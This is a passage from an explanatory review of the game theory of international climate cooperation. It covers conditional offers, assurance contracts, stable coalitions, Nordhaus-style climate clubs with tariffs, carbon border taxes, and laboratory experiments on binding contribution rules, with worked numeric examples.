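| Also in the core | 6, 6, 7.2 | 10.2, 10.8, 21.1 | 42.1 |
| Highest total payoff | 9, 4.5, 6.75 | 0, 20.3, 25.3 | 45.6 |

The theorem gives no reason to expect either of the two core outcomes. Both are Pareto-efficient and strong equilibria, but country 2 gets most of the gain in one and country 3 gets most of it in the other.

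The outcome with the highest total is not in the core, because it requires so much of country 1 that the country's payoff falls to zero. Heitzig writes that this outcome could still be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. This appears to be a mistake, since country 1 gets 5.5 without an agreement and his first theorem rules out any equilibrium that leaves a party worse off than it would be without an agreement. Country 1 would need a payment from the others to accept this outcome, as in the matching game with unequal countries.

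### How repeated play can reach an efficient outcome

With so many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes, the parties need a way to reach a good one. Reischmann's answer depends on unexploitable offers, which can never leave their makers worse off than if nobody had contributed. In the five-person example, an offer to give if at least three people do is unexploitable, because three contributors get $1.20 each. An offer to give if at least two do is exploitable, because two contributors get only 80 cents each.

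Once people are cooperating, Reischmann sets a stricter requirement that no offer can leave the person who made it contributing and worse off than they are now. Suppose four people in a group of five contribute, so that each of the four has $1.60 and the fifth has $2.60. If all four have offered to contribute only if at least four people do, anyone who withdraws ends everybody's contributions and falls back to $1. If the other three have asked for only three contributors, the fourth can withdraw while they keep contributing, and gets $2.20. The four are therefore safe only if they each ask for as many contributors as there already are.

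Reischmann then assumes that the same people play repeatedly and that each changes an offer only under two restrictions. The new offer must leave its maker no worse off if everyone else's offers stay the same, and it must be unexploitable. He proves that play can settle only on Pareto-efficient outcomes that everyone who values the good prefers to no contributions. The first restriction alone would not be enough, because many offers give their maker the same immediate result, and play could move among them forever.

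The theorem still allows free-riding. In the example, outcomes with three, four or five contributors are all stable, because a person who joins pays a dollar and gets 40 cents back. With three contributors, the group has a total of $8 instead of the $10 it would have with five. The two who stay out have $2.20 each and no reason to contribute.

When people can give any amount, they need two offers each. Suppose each of the five has offered 10 cents if the total reaches 50 cents. Each ends up with $1.10, far below the $2 they could have. If one person replaces this offer with a bigger one, such as a dollar if the total reaches $5, the new condition isn't met and that person gives nothing. The total then can't reach 50 cents, so the others give nothing either. With a second offer, each person can add the bigger offer while keeping the old one. The 10-cent offers stay in effect until all five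 people have added the bigger one, and then everyone gives a dollar and ends up with $2.

If the value of the good is not proportional to its amount, some groups may gain by withdrawing together even when everyone else then stops contributing. Reischmann proves that the stable outcomes are then those in a slightly stricter version of the core, provided that this version contains at least one outcome. He and Heitzig arrive at nearly the same set of outcomes, one by analysing repeated play and the other by analysing a single round.

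Oechssler extended the efficiency result in 2026 to many more games, including those in which parties can take several kinds of action. In this version, the rule picks a feasible outcome at random, rewrites everyone's offers to match it, and reports only the rewritten offers. The proof depends on each party treating the rewritten offers as a forecast of what the others will do next, an assumption Oechssler calls new and crucial. He warns that the process may be slow in some games. Where each party can make only one kind of contribution, he suggests always picking the feasible outcome with the largest total.

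Heitzig proves less about learning than he claims in his abstract. He assumes that each party in turn picks its favourite outcome among those the others' offers allow, and then offers anything that would leave it at least as well off. He proves that one round of this, starting from zero, leads to the core. He admits that this behaviour is not very realistic, because a party that files early would later realise that it could have asked for more. For parties that hold something back, he proves only that if the process settles, it almost surely settles in the core. He also ran 100 simulations of the three-country example, with one country revising its law each year, and after 30 years very few were still far from the core.

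The two-country example shows roughly how much a party can lose by being so accommodating. Suppose country 1 files first and accepts anything that leaves it with at least the 0.721 it gets without an agreement. Country 2 then does best by mitigating at 0.54 and having country 1 mitigate at 0.68. Country 2 gets 0.772, and country 1 still gets 0.721. Country 1 could instead offer to mitigate at 0.54 only if country 2 mitigated at 0.68 or very slightly less. It would then take nearly all the gain. Heitzig and colleagues expect countries with fast legislatures to have an advantage for this sort of reason, but only those that bargain hard would benefit.

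### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough people sign to reach a threshold set in advance. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident who helps when the others don't loses 100 units of payoff in wasted effort. One who helps when the others do gets 900, and one who stays at home while the others build gets 950.

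If the mayor promises that work will start only when enough people have turned up, nobody risks wasting effort, but a resident still gets 950 by staying at home and only 900 by turning up. If the mayor requires everyone to agree, nobody can free-ride, and each resident gets either 900 or nothing. But if walking to the town hall is any trouble, a resident who expects the others to stay away will stay away too, and the dike then doesn't get built even though everybody wants it.

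Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract deals with this pessimism by paying a bonus to the people who signed if the threshold is missed. In the example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), each contributor pays $80 for a good worth $100 to them. A person gains $20 by signing if the contract needs one more signature, and earns the bonus if it is going to fail anyway. Signing is the better choice whatever a person expects of the others, so in theory everyone signs and the organiser never pays a bonus.

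The same approach would work in the two-country example. Suppose that when only one country pledges to mitigate at 0.6, an outside fund pays it 0.01. A country that pledges then gets 0.748 if the other does too and 0.731 if it doesn't, while a country that refuses gets 0.721 either way. An offer under Heitzig's mechanism also leaves a country no worse off if the others refuse, but it leaves it no better off, so the country has no positive reason to make the offer when the others seem unlikely to respond.

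The guarantee holds only if everyone's signature is necessary and the organiser knows what the good is worth to people. Tabarrok also works out a case in which people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each person's value is known only to them. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, a profit-seeking organiser then sets the threshold at about half the group, and the project goes ahead only half the time.

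*scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum. *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information* (An, Li and Liu, 2017) adds a minimum price so that people can't collect the bonus after offering almost nothing. For an agreement between governments, someone would also have to fund the bonuses and convince the governments that they would be paid.

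### Participation thresholds

Some treaties use the same idea in a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only once a stated number of countries have joined. Tabarrok's analysis of contracts that need fewer signatures than there are people suggests that, if joining is worthwhile at the threshold, exactly the required number will join and the rest will free-ride. Each member then knows that the agreement will fail if it leaves, but with even one more member, any one of them could leave and the agreement would survive.

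In the five-person example, a threshold of two attracts nobody, because two contributors are worse off than none. The other thresholds give these payoffs if people meet them:

| Threshold | Each member | Each outsider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.20 | $2.20 | $8 |
| 4 | $1.60 | $2.60 | $9 |
| 5 | $2.00 | none | $10 |

A higher threshold is better for the group if it is met. But if one person refuses whatever happens, a threshold of five produces nothing, while a threshold of four produces almost as much as full participation. Whoever drafts the clause therefore has to guess how many parties will refuse. The theory also doesn't predict which parties will refuse. With a threshold of four, each of the five would like to be the one who stays out and gets $2.60, and there is a separate equilibrium for each of them. Without a bonus for signing, there is also an equilibrium in which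 nobody joins.

According to Reischmann, the main advantage of conditional offers is that the parties can name their own thresholds and revise them. A designer who does not know the parties' preferences may set a fixed threshold at which nobody contributes. With conditional offers, four people who find that the fifth will never join can file a threshold of 4.

### Compliance and fairness

All these results assume that parties keep the commitments in their offers. In the four-country example, the rule counts the cuts that countries are legally obliged to make, not the cuts they later achieve. If D's law stays in force but D cuts nothing, A, B and C still owe 10, 8 and 8. Their cuts total 26, less than B and C asked for, but none of the three is automatically released from its obligation. Heitzig and colleagues rely on monitoring and sanctions to address this, as in any treaty. They add that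 smooth schedules might help deter non-compliance, though they did not test this.

Smooth schedules also work better when a country has bad luck. A country in a recession could lower its own schedule, and everyone else's obligations would adjust a little instead of collapsing. But its parliament could also lower the offer after an election. The commitment then lasts only as long as the law, and the parties have to rely on the prospect of future dealings to keep one another compliant. İriş's *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game* models that kind of arrangement, in which players agree on a minimum contribution and enforce it themselves.

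The rule treats all countries alike, but the outcome can still be unfair. Every outcome in the core leaves each country at least as well off as it would be without an agreement, so a country that would do well without one can hold out for more. Countries that have already acted unconditionally have less left to offer. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that early movers write their conditions in terms of a measure that takes historical responsibility into account, so that the biggest past emitters would have to do more before any other country had to act. But those emitters would have a strong incentive to file first and choose a different measure.

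## Who joins and who stays: coalition theory and models of climate clubs

A rule for combining offers settles what each participant owes, but a country can decline to take part or leave later. Coalition theory studies that choice. Its standard result is that if countries are free to leave a treaty and gain nothing from membership except a better climate, the treaty will probably have few members or require little of them.

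### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study treaties that no third party can enforce. The first jointly determines the number of signatories, the terms of the agreement and how non-signatories respond. In the second, countries interact indefinitely and can punish one another. Both models imply that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

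Extending the two-country example to ten identical countries helps explain why. Mitigation costs each country 0.3μ², as before, but each unit of mitigation by any country now saves every country 0.06. A country acting alone mitigates at 0.1, while the efficient rate for all ten is 1.0. Each member of a coalition of m countries counts the savings to all members, so it mitigates at 0.1m, while outsiders stay at 0.1.

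The table gives a member's gain compared with a world where nobody mitigates. If a member leaves, the others adjust to what is best for the smaller group.

| Members | Each member's rate | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.489 |

Two countries do better together than apart, and a third is indifferent to joining. A coalition of four is unstable because a member gains by leaving. It saves 0.045 in mitigation costs and loses only 0.036 from the extra climate damage, even though the other three reduce their mitigation from 0.4 to 0.3 each. If all ten countries join, each gets a payoff of 0.300, compared with 0.057 without an agreement, but any one of them could get 0.489 by leaving.

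Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the small coalition paradox. In his version, ten identical countries form five pairs, and the average carbon price is a fifth of the efficient one. A stable coalition has two or three members regardless of the number of countries or the damage per tonne of carbon, so it covers a smaller share of emissions as the number of countries grows. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, likewise reports a limit of three members in a standard model.

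A treaty can attract more members by requiring less of them. Suppose the ten countries agree to do only a third of what would be best for the coalition. Each then mitigates 0.33, and if one left, the others would each drop to 0.30. A member gets 0.167 by staying and 0.165 by leaving, so all ten stay. Total mitigation is 3.3, which is about twice what a coalition of three and seven outsiders would manage but only a third of the efficient total. Harstad credits Finus and Maus with the observation that a modest treaty may achieve more in this way.

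His survey also describes how the prospect of a short agreement can enlarge a coalition. Countries invest less in clean technology under short agreements, because a country that has invested can expect a tighter emissions limit at the next negotiation. If a small coalition would choose a short agreement in the hope of gaining members later, a country that stays out causes this underinvestment and suffers from it too. This makes free-riding less attractive, so more countries join.

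### Withdrawing cuts and withholding benefits

The members of the ten-country coalition could threaten to all return to mitigating at 0.1 if anyone defects, which is harsher than adjusting. If the other nine keep mitigating at 1.0 until they notice, the defector gains 0.243 in the first period. It then loses 0.243 in every later period, because everyone's payoff falls from 0.300 to 0.057. A country that gives the future enough weight would not defect.

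The threat is weak because the nine other countries would have to carry it out. They would get 0.249 each by continuing as a coalition of nine, but only 0.057 by giving up. Once a country has defected, they therefore have good reason to forgive it or carry on without it. For this reason, Barrett's repeated game allows only renegotiation-proof agreements, in which the countries that have to punish would not all prefer starting again to punishing.

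A milder punishment does less harm but deters less. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) shows this trade-off in a game where players contribute to a common pot for a fixed number of periods and accumulated deposits give them a reason to keep contributing near the end. The harshest response to a defection is for everyone to stop contributing, which in a climate treaty would mean no emission cuts at all. If some players continue, the defector keeps free-riding on them, so deterring defection takes a larger final reward. For instance, with four of eight players still contributing, the defector gets half of what the pot would pay if all eight contributed.

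*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls the threat to withdraw one's own cuts collective reciprocity, because the punishment falls on everybody. Under club reciprocity, members deny the defector a benefit that they can keep for themselves, such as access to their markets. The threat of collapse also becomes less effective as a group grows, since each country is less likely to believe that its own defection would make the treaty collapse. Denying a benefit avoids this problem, and in the ten-country example, a benefit worth more than 0.243 would keep every country at the efficient rate.

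Nordhaus makes a related distinction between internal and external penalties. An internal penalty uses only moves in the original game, such as cutting emissions less. An external penalty changes the payoffs by adding something from outside that game. In his example, members of a treaty to protect whales put a duty on imports from a country that breaks it.

### Making up a shortfall later

An agreement can penalize free-riding without abandoning cooperation. In *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (2011), Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou proposed a rule under which a country that falls short in one period owes more in the next, and the others owe correspondingly less.

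In the two-country example, suppose both countries owe 0.6 and country 1 mitigates only 0.5. Country 1 gains 0.015 that year, and country 2 loses 0.018. The following year, country 1's obligation might rise to 0.7 and country 2's fall to 0.5. If both comply, country 1 gets 0.709 instead of the usual 0.748, so it loses more than it gained. Country 2 gets 0.781, which more than makes up for its loss. Total mitigation in the second year is still 1.2, the efficient amount.

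Unlike a return to selfish behaviour, this punishment benefits the country that imposes it, so country 2 has no reason to forgive. It is also proportionate, so a country that narrowly misses its target because of a cold winter has only a small debt to work off, and the agreement survives.

But country 1 has to accept the larger obligation. If it kept refusing, its debt would grow while country 2's obligation shrank, until country 2 did no more than it would have done anyway. Repayment still depends on the threat that the others will stop cutting. The rule therefore assumes that the countries expect to keep dealing with one another, care enough about later periods and can observe each other's shortfalls. A debt left in the final period would never be repaid, and a country with a large one might prefer to leave the treaty.

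### Nordhaus's climate club

A climate club adds an external penalty. In Nordhaus's version, members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, for example $25 per tonne of CO₂, and may reach it with a tax, a market in emission permits, or both. They put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A government deciding whether to join compares the cost of the carbon price with the cost of the tariff, and would have a reason to join even if it cared nothing about the climate.

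Nordhaus borrowed the idea from the economics of clubs, and notes that trade agreements and military alliances have overcome free-riding in the same way. A club works if there is something to share, if each member gains even after paying dues, if members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much loss to themselves, and if no member wants to leave. The tariff gives members a way to penalise outsiders, which climate treaties have mostly lacked.

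Nordhaus calculates that without sanctions only coalitions with minimal emissions cuts are stable, but that a fairly low tariff brings high participation at carbon prices up to $50. Bourany (2025) reports in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* that all 15 regions in Nordhaus's model join when the carbon price is at most $25 and the tariff is above 10%.

Participation depends so much on the price because the cost of mitigation rises faster than the amount of mitigation. In the ten-country example, a country that stays outside gains 0.243 if the others mitigate at 1.0 but only 0.048 if they mitigate at 0.5, so halving the target cuts the penalty needed to deter it from staying outside to about a fifth.

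The tariff does not depend on a product's carbon content because its purpose is to make staying outside the club expensive. A tariff based on carbon content would usually be too small for that. Bourany puts the carbon content of production at roughly 0.3 kg of CO₂ per dollar, so a charge of $100 per tonne would add about 3% to the price of an average import. To replace the 50% tariff in his preferred club, members would have to charge $1,250 per tonne at the border, more than ten times what they charge their own firms.

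A climate club that discriminates against outsiders could break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which generally require a member to give every other member the trade terms that it gives its most favoured partner. Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017), in *The Club Approach*, suggest three ways round this problem. The club could rely on the exception for conserving natural resources, present itself as a preferential trade agreement, or persuade WTO members to create a new exception. They doubt that members would agree to a new exception, since clubs are needed only because countries disagree about climate policy. Bourany finds that the club would lose much of its power if the rules required it to charge the same carbon price at the border as at home.

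### Why carbon border taxes do so little

A country that prices carbon at home can also tax the carbon in its imports without forming a club, as the European Union does with its border levy. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares this use of trade policy with its use in a climate club, using a model of the world economy with 18 industries and 19 countries or regions, based on data from 2014.

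In the first scenario, each government taxes carbon at the rate that reflects the damage to its own residents, and global emissions fall by 5.4% from their level under existing policies. When governments also adopt the border taxes that are best for each of them, the total reduction is 6.6%. Globally optimal carbon prices would reduce emissions by 41.0%. Compared with emissions under the domestic taxes alone, adding border taxes cuts emissions by only 1.3%, while optimal pricing cuts them by 37.6%. The headline figure of 3.4% is the first of these cuts as a share of the second, calculated before rounding.

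Farrokhi and Lashkaripour offer three explanations:

- The tax depends on the average carbon intensity of a whole industry in the exporting country. A single firm that cleans up barely changes the average, so it pays the same tax and has no reason to bother.
- Most emissions come from goods and services that rarely cross a border. Industries whose trade is worth less than 15% of their output cause more than 80% of emissions from production.
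- Lower demand for fossil fuels makes them cheaper, and countries without a carbon tax burn more. Saudi Arabia's emissions rise by 11.5% with border taxes, compared with 4.8% under domestic carbon taxes alone.

The first problem may not apply fully to the European levy, which aims to measure the emissions of individual firms where possible. The other two would remain even with perfect measurement. Border taxes also lower global consumption by about 0.5%, a large loss for so small a reduction in emissions.

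### How the founders set the price

The same model gives a much better result when members use trade policy to punish countries for staying out. A group of founders first announces a carbon tax. Countries that join adopt the tax and trade freely with other members. Members set tariffs and export subsidies on trade with outsiders at the levels best for themselves. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon tax at which every country joins.

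| Founders | Highest carbon tax ($ per tonne of CO₂) | Fall in global emissions | Share of optimal reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | 53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | 89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The founders matter because losing access to a larger market is a heavier penalty. When the EU and the US found the club at a tax of $53, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join. Each new member makes the penalty heavier for those still outside, and Australia and India join last. In the final outcome everyone is a member, so nobody faces a penalty. The order of joining comes from the method used to solve the model, so it isn't a forecast.

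Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that every country still joins the club when outsiders can retaliate with the tariffs that suit them best. Bourany assumes in his main results that outsiders do nothing, but he also studies what happens if they retaliate together. A club with a high carbon price and moderate tariffs then becomes less stable, because leaving is more attractive. But a large enough club can threaten a trade war so costly that the outsiders give in. The outcome depends heavily on which countries would be on each side, and a government considering membership could easily misjudge it.

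It is less clear whether members would impose the penalties. Tariffs are a more believable threat than ceasing to cut emissions, since a large importer can gain from a moderate tariff by pushing down the price it pays foreign sellers. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour use tariffs of this kind. But retaliation can wipe out the gain, and a government may not want to raise import prices or offend an ally. Hovi and colleagues report Barrett's observation that several environmental agreements require joint research but do not encourage members to withhold the results from outsiders, probably because withholding them would hurt the members too. Hovi and colleagues answer that governments sometimes accept losses to punish others, as the EU and the US did with sanctions on Russia.

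The model also holds founders to a weaker test than other countries. Other countries join only if membership is better for them than staying out while the club continues. Founders are assumed to follow the rules, and only have to end up better off than under existing policies. The EU passes that test when it founds a club alone, with a welfare gain of about 0.7%, compared with less than 0.4% from the best policy it could adopt by itself. But the test compares founding a club only with existing policies, not with leaving the work to the other founders. Full cooperation among the ten countries in the earlier example would therefore pass too, since each gets 0.300 instead of 0.057.

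The estimates of how much governments care about climate damage are open to question too. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour infer them from environmental taxes, which implies that the US government values the damage at $7 per tonne and the EU at $53. Governments also tax fuel to raise revenue, so these figures may reflect budget needs as much as concern for the climate. But the results were similar when they used separate estimates of the damage to each country.

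### Poorer countries and the price of membership

A club that every country eventually joins can still be a bad deal for some of them. A country may accept a carbon tax that slows its development only because a tariff would hurt it more. Bourany therefore asks which club would be best for the world as a whole, counting a dollar as worth more to poor people than to rich ones. In his model, a planner chooses the members, the carbon tax and the tariff together, such that no country or group of countries wants to leave.

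If no country could leave, the best tax would be $130 per tonne. This is below the full damage a tonne causes because the planner cannot compensate poor countries for the burden of the tax. If countries can leave, the best club has a $110 tax and a 50% tariff on outsiders. Russia, some other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria stay out.

The planner sets the carbon tax $20 lower to keep developing countries in South Asia and Africa, and several in the Middle East, inside the club. Raising the tariff instead would not work, because a tariff can take from a country at most what it gains from trade. If a carbon tax costs a country more than that, no tariff will bring it in. The oil and gas exporters are the extreme case, since they sell the product that the club is trying to phase out and trade relatively little else. Including them would require a tax so low that the world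 is better off leaving them out.

Bourany's result differs from the universal clubs of Farrokhi and Lashkaripour mainly because he lets some countries stay outside if that makes a higher price possible, while they require every country to join and accept whatever price that allows. His planner also has no founders to satisfy and can choose any tariff. Real negotiators would have less freedom, so $110 is better read as an upper estimate than as a likely result.

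Payments could reduce the burden on poor members. Bourany considers a fund that passes part of the carbon tax revenue to poorer economies, and finds that they gain much more than the rich ones lose, but that the rich countries would leave if the fund became too large. The limit appears to be about $350 billion. The paper prints "millions", but Bourany compares the figure with the $300 billion a year agreed at the 2024 UN climate conference. A tariff on oil and gas would put more direct pressure on exporters, because it would reduce the income they are trying to protect. When Bourany adds this tariff to the model's other penalties, every country joins and the club achieves the globally optimal policy.

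### Club benefits with conditional pledges

None of these club models lets members promise deeper cuts in return for a newcomer's membership. Hovi and colleagues added such promises in a simulation with 141 actors (140 countries and the EU), which together produce about 98% of global emissions. Members must spend 1% of their GDP on mitigation. A few enthusiastic founders are willing to start the club alone, and they stay unless it leaves them worse off than having no club. All other countries join only if they benefit from joining.

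In the simulation, members can make joining worthwhile in two ways. They can give each other preferential access to their markets, which becomes more valuable as the club grows. They can also make conditional pledges to increase their own mitigation if a particular country joins. Each member decides how much to offer by estimating how much it would benefit from the newcomer's emissions cuts. If the members' combined offer makes joining worthwhile for the newcomer, the two sides make a deal.

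The table shows the share of global emissions covered by the final club, first without conditional pledges and then with them. Each column assumes a different value for market access, expressed as its worth to the EU or the US in a club of just those two.

| Founders | No trade benefit | About 0.3% of GDP | About 0.6% of GDP | About 0.75% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0%, 0% | 36%, 50% | 61%, 79% | 100%, 100% |
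| US | 0%, 0% | 41%, 47% | 47%, 77% | 100%, 100% |
| EU and US | 0%, 50% | 50%, 56% | 61%, 79% | 100%, 100% |
| China | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 76% | 0%, 100% |
| 30 most vulnerable countries | 0%, 30% | 30%, 44% | 30%, 80% | 30%, 100% |

Conditional pledges achieve little by themselves. An extra emissions cut benefits the whole world, so the country that members want to attract receives only a small share of the benefit. If the EU or the US starts a club alone, China joins in response to a pledge, but the club then becomes unprofitable for its founder and collapses. If the EU and the US start the club together, China joins and the club survives.

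The pledges make the largest difference when trade benefits have already brought a country close to joining. At a trade benefit of about 0.6% of GDP, they raise coverage from 61% to 79% for a club founded by the EU and the US. They let the club add medium-sized emitters one at a time, whereas without them it either stops at a few large emitters or, if the trade benefit is very large, suddenly attracts nearly every country.

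Estimates of the benefits of a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the US range from 0.2% to 0.5% of GDP, so the 0.3% column is the most realistic. In that column, the pledges add only 6 percentage points for the joint founders and 14 for the EU alone. The researchers themselves consider the 0.75% column, where almost every club becomes universal, very optimistic. Participation also depends on the assumed climate damage. When Hovi and colleagues halved it, little cooperation remained unless the trade benefit was large.

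To account for rivalry between members, Hovi and colleagues reran the simulation with a political penalty for cooperating with a country that had been an opponent in a recent military dispute. The overall pattern held, but deals based on conditional pledges between major emitters did worse, mainly because China had been in disputes with both the US and India.

The simulation assumes that no emissions move to countries outside the club, that every member complies, and that members carry out a conditional pledge as soon as the newcomer joins. A real newcomer would have to join first and risk that the members don't deliver. If it expected them to deliver only half of the extra cuts, they would have to promise twice as much, and some of the deals that are barely worthwhile for everyone in the simulation would no longer be possible.

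## Laboratory experiments with binding conditional rules

A country that joins a climate club can't be sure the other members will deliver the cuts they promised. Economists can remove this uncertainty in the laboratory by having a computer collect what participants agreed to pay. They can then give similar groups different rules and compare how much each group contributes.

### Three ways to negotiate

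Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested three negotiating rules on 212 people in Munich. Participants in groups of four each received some money and could invest part of it in a project that paid the whole group. Their returns were deliberately unequal. Each unit invested paid 0.4 units each to players A and B, 0.8 to C and 0.6 to D, for a group total of 2.2. C and D gained nothing from investment beyond a total of 300, so the group did best with a total investment of 300, or 75 per player. But players got back less than one unit for each unit they invested, so a selfish player would invest nothing.

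The table gives the resulting payoffs. The last column assumes that the other three players invest 80 each, the amount the theory predicts for three selfish players under the uniform rule described below.

| Player | Money at the start | If all invest 75 | If only this player stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 245 | 296 |
| B | 120 | 165 | 216 |
| C | 100 | 265 | 292 |
| D | 80 | 185 | 224 |

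Before investing, each player decided whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to make and revise proposals on a screen that also showed what each proposal would pay. They then made commitments, which the computer enforced as minimum investments. Players who stayed out could invest any amount. Everyone played five rounds, with new partners each time and instructions that did not mention the climate. The experimenters paid them for one round picked at random, about €20 on average.

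Each group negotiated under one of these rules:

- With individual commitments, each participant decides only their own investment, as countries do under the Paris Agreement.
- With a tailored package, the participants negotiate a list that gives an investment for each of them. The list binds them only if they all accept it. Schmidt and Ockenfels compare this to the attempt to assign national emission caps in the Kyoto negotiations.
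- With a uniform common commitment, each participant proposes a minimum investment for everybody, and the lowest proposal binds them all.

### Why an ambitious proposal is safe

As in the earlier ten-player game, a high proposal costs nothing if someone else's is lower. If all four players join and A's proposal is the lowest, raising it by one unit makes everyone invest one more. A pays one unit and gets back four times 0.4, or 1.6, compared with 0.4 under individual commitments.

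A therefore does best to propose the minimum that A wants everyone to meet, whatever the others propose. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant strategy, one that never does worse than the alternatives and sometimes does better. A and B want a minimum of 85, while C and D want 75. The lower number binds, so the group invests exactly 300.

The rule protects participants from free riding by one another, but not by people who stay out. If A joins with two other players, A still gets back 1.2 for each unit contributed and has reason to propose a high minimum. If A joins with only one other player, A gets back 0.8 and should propose zero. As the table shows, each player would do better outside the agreement if the other three went ahead without them. Selfish players would therefore not all join, and the main doubt about the uniform rule before the experiment was whether enough people would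 take part.

### What the groups did

Most participants joined under every rule. The table gives commitments and investments as a percentage of the level that is best for the group, averaged over all participants, including those who did not join.

| Rule | Participation | Commitment | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments, enforced | 83% | 40% | 45% |
| Tailored package, enforced | 88% | 33% | 48% |
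| Uniform commitment, enforced | 82% | 73% | 83% |
| Individual commitments, not enforced | 83% | 65% | 34% |
| Tailored package, not enforced | 89% | 25% | 34% |
| Uniform commitment, not enforced | 87% | 78% | 52% |

With enforcement, groups under the uniform rule invested almost twice as much as groups under the other two rules. Participation was slightly lower than with the tailored package, but far too slightly to cancel the gain. Investment exceeded commitments under all three rules because some people gave more than they owed.

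Individual commitments and tailored packages failed for different reasons. People who made individual commitments always had an agreement, since no one else had to consent, but they committed an average of 48% of the best level. When people accepted a tailored package, they committed 87%, close to the 89% committed under the uniform rule, but only 43% of the package negotiations ended in agreement.

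Most participants did not think the three-minute limit was too short. Asked afterwards whether they had needed more time, 62.5% chose one of the two answers that most strongly disagreed, and only 12.5% chose one of the two that most strongly agreed. The theory suggests that the difficulty lay in agreeing on how to divide the burden. Many packages would have been efficient, but none gave the four players equal payoffs. Each player preferred a package in which the others paid more, and any player could veto an agreement.

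The uniform rule does not account for these differences, which makes agreement easier but not necessarily fair. An investment of 75 took nearly all of D's money and less than half of A's. All four gained compared with no investment, but C gained 165 units while A and B gained 45 each. A group that insisted on equal gains would have had to return to negotiating a package.

The results also worsened as people played more rounds. The main text reports that investment fell by about 2 percentage points a round, with no trend in participation. A regression in the appendix shows a steeper decline under the enforced rules, with investment falling by 3.8 units a round (about 5% of the optimal 75) and participation by 2.3 percentage points. Five rounds are too few to tell where the decline would have stopped.

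### The same rules without enforcement

Schmidt and Ockenfels repeated the experiment with 152 other people who could break their agreements at no cost. Selfish players would then invest nothing under any rule, but the participants invested 52% of the best level under the uniform rule and 34% under each of the others.

When promises were not binding, people promised more in individual commitments, 65% compared with 40%, and then invested less. Under the uniform rule, they promised 78% and invested 52%. Schmidt and Ockenfels think many people dislike breaking a promise, or break it only in part, and other experiments on honesty support this.

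The uniform rule without enforcement led to slightly more investment than the other two rules with it (52% compared with 45% and 48%), and the difference was statistically significant. Enforcement added 31 percentage points to investment under the uniform rule, but only 11 under individual commitments and 14 under the tailored package, because strict enforcement can't do much when people have promised little or failed to agree.

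### When the players were identical

In a third experiment, the researchers gave all four players the same amount of money and the same return of 0.55 per unit. The uniform rule no longer outperformed the tailored package. Groups invested 57% of the best level under the uniform rule, 58% under the tailored package and 41% with individual commitments.

Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that the uniform rule had done better among unequal players mainly because those players had no obvious package to agree on, whereas identical players can agree that everyone contributes the same. But this explains only part of the change. With identical players, investment under package negotiation rose from 48% to 58%, and around half of the negotiations still failed. The larger change was under the uniform rule, where investment fell from 83% to 57% and participation fell from 82% to 63%.

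One possible reason is that free-riding was safer in the game with identical players. Each player got back 0.55 per unit invested, so two players who bound each other got back 1.1 and had reason to invest. Someone who stayed out could therefore expect even a pair to go ahead. In the unequal game, a pair that included A or B would commit to nothing, so the agreement was more likely to collapse if people stayed out. If so, the uniform rule did so well among unequal players partly because staying out was riskier for them.

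### Conditional offers between five people

The conditional contribution mechanism lets people make a contribution depend on how many others contribute, which the rules in Munich did not allow. It then finds the largest contributions that satisfy everyone's conditions. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, reported the first test of the yes-or-no version that Reischmann and Oechssler later published.

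He put 195 people, mainly students in Heidelberg, in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. Each person had 10 points a round and could contribute all of them or none. Each contribution gave every group member 6 points. A lone contributor therefore finished the round with 6 points instead of 10, but two contributors had 12 each, and everyone had 30 if all five contributed.

Some groups used a voluntary rule, under which people decided whether to contribute. In the others, people made conditional offers, and the computer worked out who had to contribute. Contributions started at similar levels under both rules but fell over time under the voluntary rule, as they usually do in such experiments. In the last ten rounds, people contributed 93% of the time with conditional offers and 60% of the time under the voluntary rule.

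In other groups, each person had a one-in-five chance of getting no benefit from the project, and only they knew whether they would benefit. Nearly all of those who got no benefit refused to contribute. In the last ten rounds, the rest contributed 81% of the time with conditional offers, compared with 53% under the voluntary rule. Conditional offers worked even in groups where at least one member had nothing to gain, although these groups took longer to coordinate. The other members could still make their contributions depend on one another while leaving out anyone who wouldn't benefit.

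When everyone knew the payoffs, 92% of the outcomes with conditional offers were Pareto-efficient, as were all outcomes in the last four rounds. An efficient outcome can still include some free-riding, because an outcome with only four contributors also counts as efficient, although the group then has 130 points in total instead of 150. When people knew only their own benefits, about three-quarters of the outcomes were efficient, and contributions fell sharply at the end. Some people tried to free-ride on an arrangement that needed all its contributors, which caused it to collapse.

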